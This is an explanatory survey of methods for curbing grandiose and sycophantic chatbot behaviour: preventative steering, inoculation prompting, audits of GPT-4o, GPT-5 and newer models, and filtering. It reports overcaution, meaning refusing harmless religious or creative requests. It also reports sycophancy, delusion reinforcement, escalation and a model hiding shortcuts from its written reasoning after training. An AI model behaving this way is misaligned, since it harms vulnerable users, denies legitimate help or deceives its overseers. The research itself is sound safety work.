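Sometimes a developer wants to keep training data that teaches a bad habit, because it also teaches something useful. Preventative steering adds a concept vector v for the habit to the model's activations during fine-tuning:

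activation during training = h + c × v

where c is the strength. The developer removes the vector before anyone uses the model. Adding grandiosity in order to prevent it sounds backwards, but the vector already supplies the trait that the data calls for, so training has less reason to build it into the parameters.

Chen and Arditi (2025) tested this in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 recent facts, which raised its accuracy on them from about 6% to 93% but also made it more likely to invent things. They then looked for the steering strength that returned invention to its original level. At that level, accuracy on the new facts was 79% with preventative steering and 37% when the vector was subtracted from the finished model. Preventative steering also left general knowledge intact.

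Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) suppressed sycophancy less completely in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models on sycophantic data at different steering strengths. Without steering, each model's sycophancy score was at least 89%. At the highest strength, the score was still 28% for Llama 3.1 8B, 60% for Qwen2.5-7B and 76% for Qwen2.5-14B.

Steering also changed how often the models complied with harmful requests. On one benchmark, the success rate of attacks at the highest steering strength rose from 8.2% to 11.9% for Llama and fell from 20% to 14% for the smaller Qwen model. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so shifts this small could be noise. But a vector for hallucination cut successful attacks on the smaller Qwen model from 72.3% to 4.4% while leaving its hallucination score at 77%. A grandiosity vector could similarly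 affect refusals more than grandiosity.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting has a similar aim but uses words instead of a vector. The developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to each fine-tuning example, then leaves it out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When "You always speak in Spanish" preceded every example, the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals. For grandiose data, the instruction could be "You tell every user that they have been chosen".

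Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model in general. Tokens that a model already predicts well have small gradients, so training changes the model less when an instruction makes the trait more probable.

With this technique, a single line, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three different datasets. But the wording matters a lot. In Wichers and colleagues' arithmetic test, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Instructions that asked for praise made the finished model praise users less but mostly didn't stop it from agreeing with wrong answers. An instruction asking for flattery might likewise fail to reduce promises of initiation, so each part of grandiose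 escalation may need its own instruction.

Inoculation prompts usually work better if they bring out the trait in the model before training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that they often failed to bring out harmful behaviour, perhaps because the original model refused. Refusal may be less of a problem for grandiosity, since most chatbots will agree to play a guru. Wichers and colleagues tested the method only with supervised fine-tuning, and in their preliminary experiments the protection sometimes weakened with longer training.

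### What the audit of GPT-4o and GPT-5 measured

Developers rarely publish the effect of each change, so outsiders often have to compare finished models. Kirgis and colleagues published the most detailed comparison of ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 in April 2026. The table gives the average strength of each behaviour per turn, across 14 conversations with each version. Scores can exceed 3 because a reply can contain several instances of a behaviour.

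| Behaviour | ChatGPT-4o, chat | ChatGPT-4o, API | ChatGPT-5, chat | ChatGPT-5, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All negative behaviours** | 7.40 | 12.70 | 2.26 | 1.95 |
| Delusion reinforcement | 3.57 | 6.59 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| Escalation | 1.73 | 3.01 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Sycophancy | 1.66 | 1.98 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Harmful advice | 0.44 | 1.12 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| **All positive behaviours** | 2.39 | 0.29 | 3.22 | 5.05 |
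| Pushback | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| De-escalation | 0.65 | 0.14 | 1.04 | 1.63 |
| Redirection | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.89 | 1.29 |
| Referral to outside help | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 1.50 |

In the chat app, ChatGPT-5 showed 84% less escalation and 53% less sycophancy than ChatGPT-4o. Negative behaviour fell by 3.7 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance, while positive behaviour rose by less than one. ChatGPT-5 apparently did less harm without becoming clearly better at challenging the user. It behaved much more like ChatGPT-4o in the few conversations that began with open-ended intellectual questions, which are the closest to asking about Molech.

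These scores can show that two products behave differently and that a company can release a less escalatory one, but not which change was responsible. The two models may differ in pretraining data, rewards, system prompts and safety filters. ChatGPT-4o's negative score differed by 5.30 between the chat app and the API, slightly more than the 5.14 difference between the two models in the chat app. According to OpenAI, the API version is the model used in the app. If so, a system prompt, a filter or another layer around the model can matter as much as replacing the model.

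### Measurements on newer models

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on 589 excerpts from real conversations in which 18 users had experienced delusions. At each user message, the model received the original transcript up to that point and wrote the next reply. The transcript often already contained grandiose replies from another chatbot, so the test partly measures whether a model can recover.

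In excerpts chosen for delusional behaviour, 86.2% of the original replies showed it, compared with 15.6% of GPT-5.4's. That comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the researchers had selected conversations that went badly. When they ran GPT-4o again on the same excerpts, 50.3% of its replies showed the behaviour, which is a fairer baseline and still leaves a large improvement.

Newer models didn't always do better. The older GPT-4 Turbo scored 32.3%, better than GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.1%, and Grok 4.20 without reasoning scored about 70%. Claude Opus 4.7 showed unhealthy relationship behaviours, such as romantic affection, in 27.0% of replies, twice as often as the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5. Developers have since released newer models, so these figures may not describe current chatbots.

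### How a repair can fail

Training or steering against the behaviour risks overcorrection. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent 15 models the same 30 messages from a simulated user who slowly became psychotic. Claude Haiku 4.5 described the user's experiences in clinical terms by the third message and suggested on 28 of the 30 days that he stop talking to it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other models never recognised the problem. Each model had only one conversation, but the results suggest that developers can make a model too cautious or not cautious enough.

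A model overcorrected for grandiosity might refuse to explain a Bible verse, help a pagan plan a ceremony or write a speech for a Warhammer prophet. When Lu and colleagues steered pretrained models towards the assistant end of the axis, the models mentioned spiritual or religious purposes much less often. The tests of the cap didn't include creative writing or questions about religion. Tang and colleagues measured compliance with unsafe requests, so their results don't show whether a model has started refusing harmless ones.

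A repair could also pass a test of a single reply but fail later in a long conversation. After adjusting for how the chatbot had already behaved, Moore and colleagues found that adding 100 earlier messages raised GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points. One of Kirgis and colleagues' graders noted that ChatGPT-4o calmed the user for five turns, then began to escalate rapidly around the seventh.

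Training can also hide a sign of the behaviour without removing the tendency. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

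A chatbot trained not to write "you have been chosen" might similarly learn to write "few people see what you see". Inoculation can also leave a tendency in place. Tan and colleagues' inoculated models still gave misaligned answers under some system prompts, including "You write insecure code", which hadn't appeared in training. Developers should test a repaired chatbot with new wordings and with prompts designed to bring the old behaviour back.

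### Comparison with filtering

No study seems to compare filtering with training as ways to reduce grandiose replies. The closest comparisons are about toxicity, and their results conflict. In Coalson and colleagues' experiment, a classifier filter did slightly better than preference training, though the test favoured the filter. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a model pretrained on data that included 4chan and then given preference training was less toxic than one pretrained only on clean text.

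Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned a model on restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambiance went with a high rating, then tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern. Training on this data instead of clean data lowered the model's accuracy, but the best inoculation prompt recovered most of the loss. So inoculation can sometimes work nearly as well as removing the problem from the data, at least for a simple pattern.

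Filtering the training data adds little computation to a planned pretraining run, but a developer with a finished model would have to repeat the whole run. An inoculation prompt adds one line to each fine-tuning example. Preference training may need only a few thousand pairs, although checking long conversations afterwards could take more resources than the training itself.

OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt two days after completing the release and restored the old model soon afterwards. A pretraining filter can't help users this quickly because it doesn't change the model they are already using.

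Filtering requires judging whether a page is harmful before anyone knows how a chatbot will use it. Preference pairs can train the chatbot to respond according to the request, giving a plain answer to someone who asks about a television show and writing an invocation for a novelist who requests one. Steering can be imprecise because a vector for one trait can also change another.

Filtering the training data has produced the most durable result, but that result concerns knowledge of dangerous biology. Filtering has protected models less consistently against harmful behaviour, which is more like grandiosity than knowledge is. Rewarding a style in later training could also revive it after filtering had made it rare. System prompts and caps stop working as soon as someone removes them, and changes from post-training can weaken when the developer trains the model again.

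**Side effects.** Filtering the training data mainly risks leaving gaps in what the model knows, such as who Molech was. It may also make the model harder to correct, because the model has seen few examples of the bad style. Training and steering are more likely to change how the model treats people, by making it refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones. A developer can undo a bad prompt or restore an earlier version of the model within a day, but needs more training to teach the model history that the filter removed.
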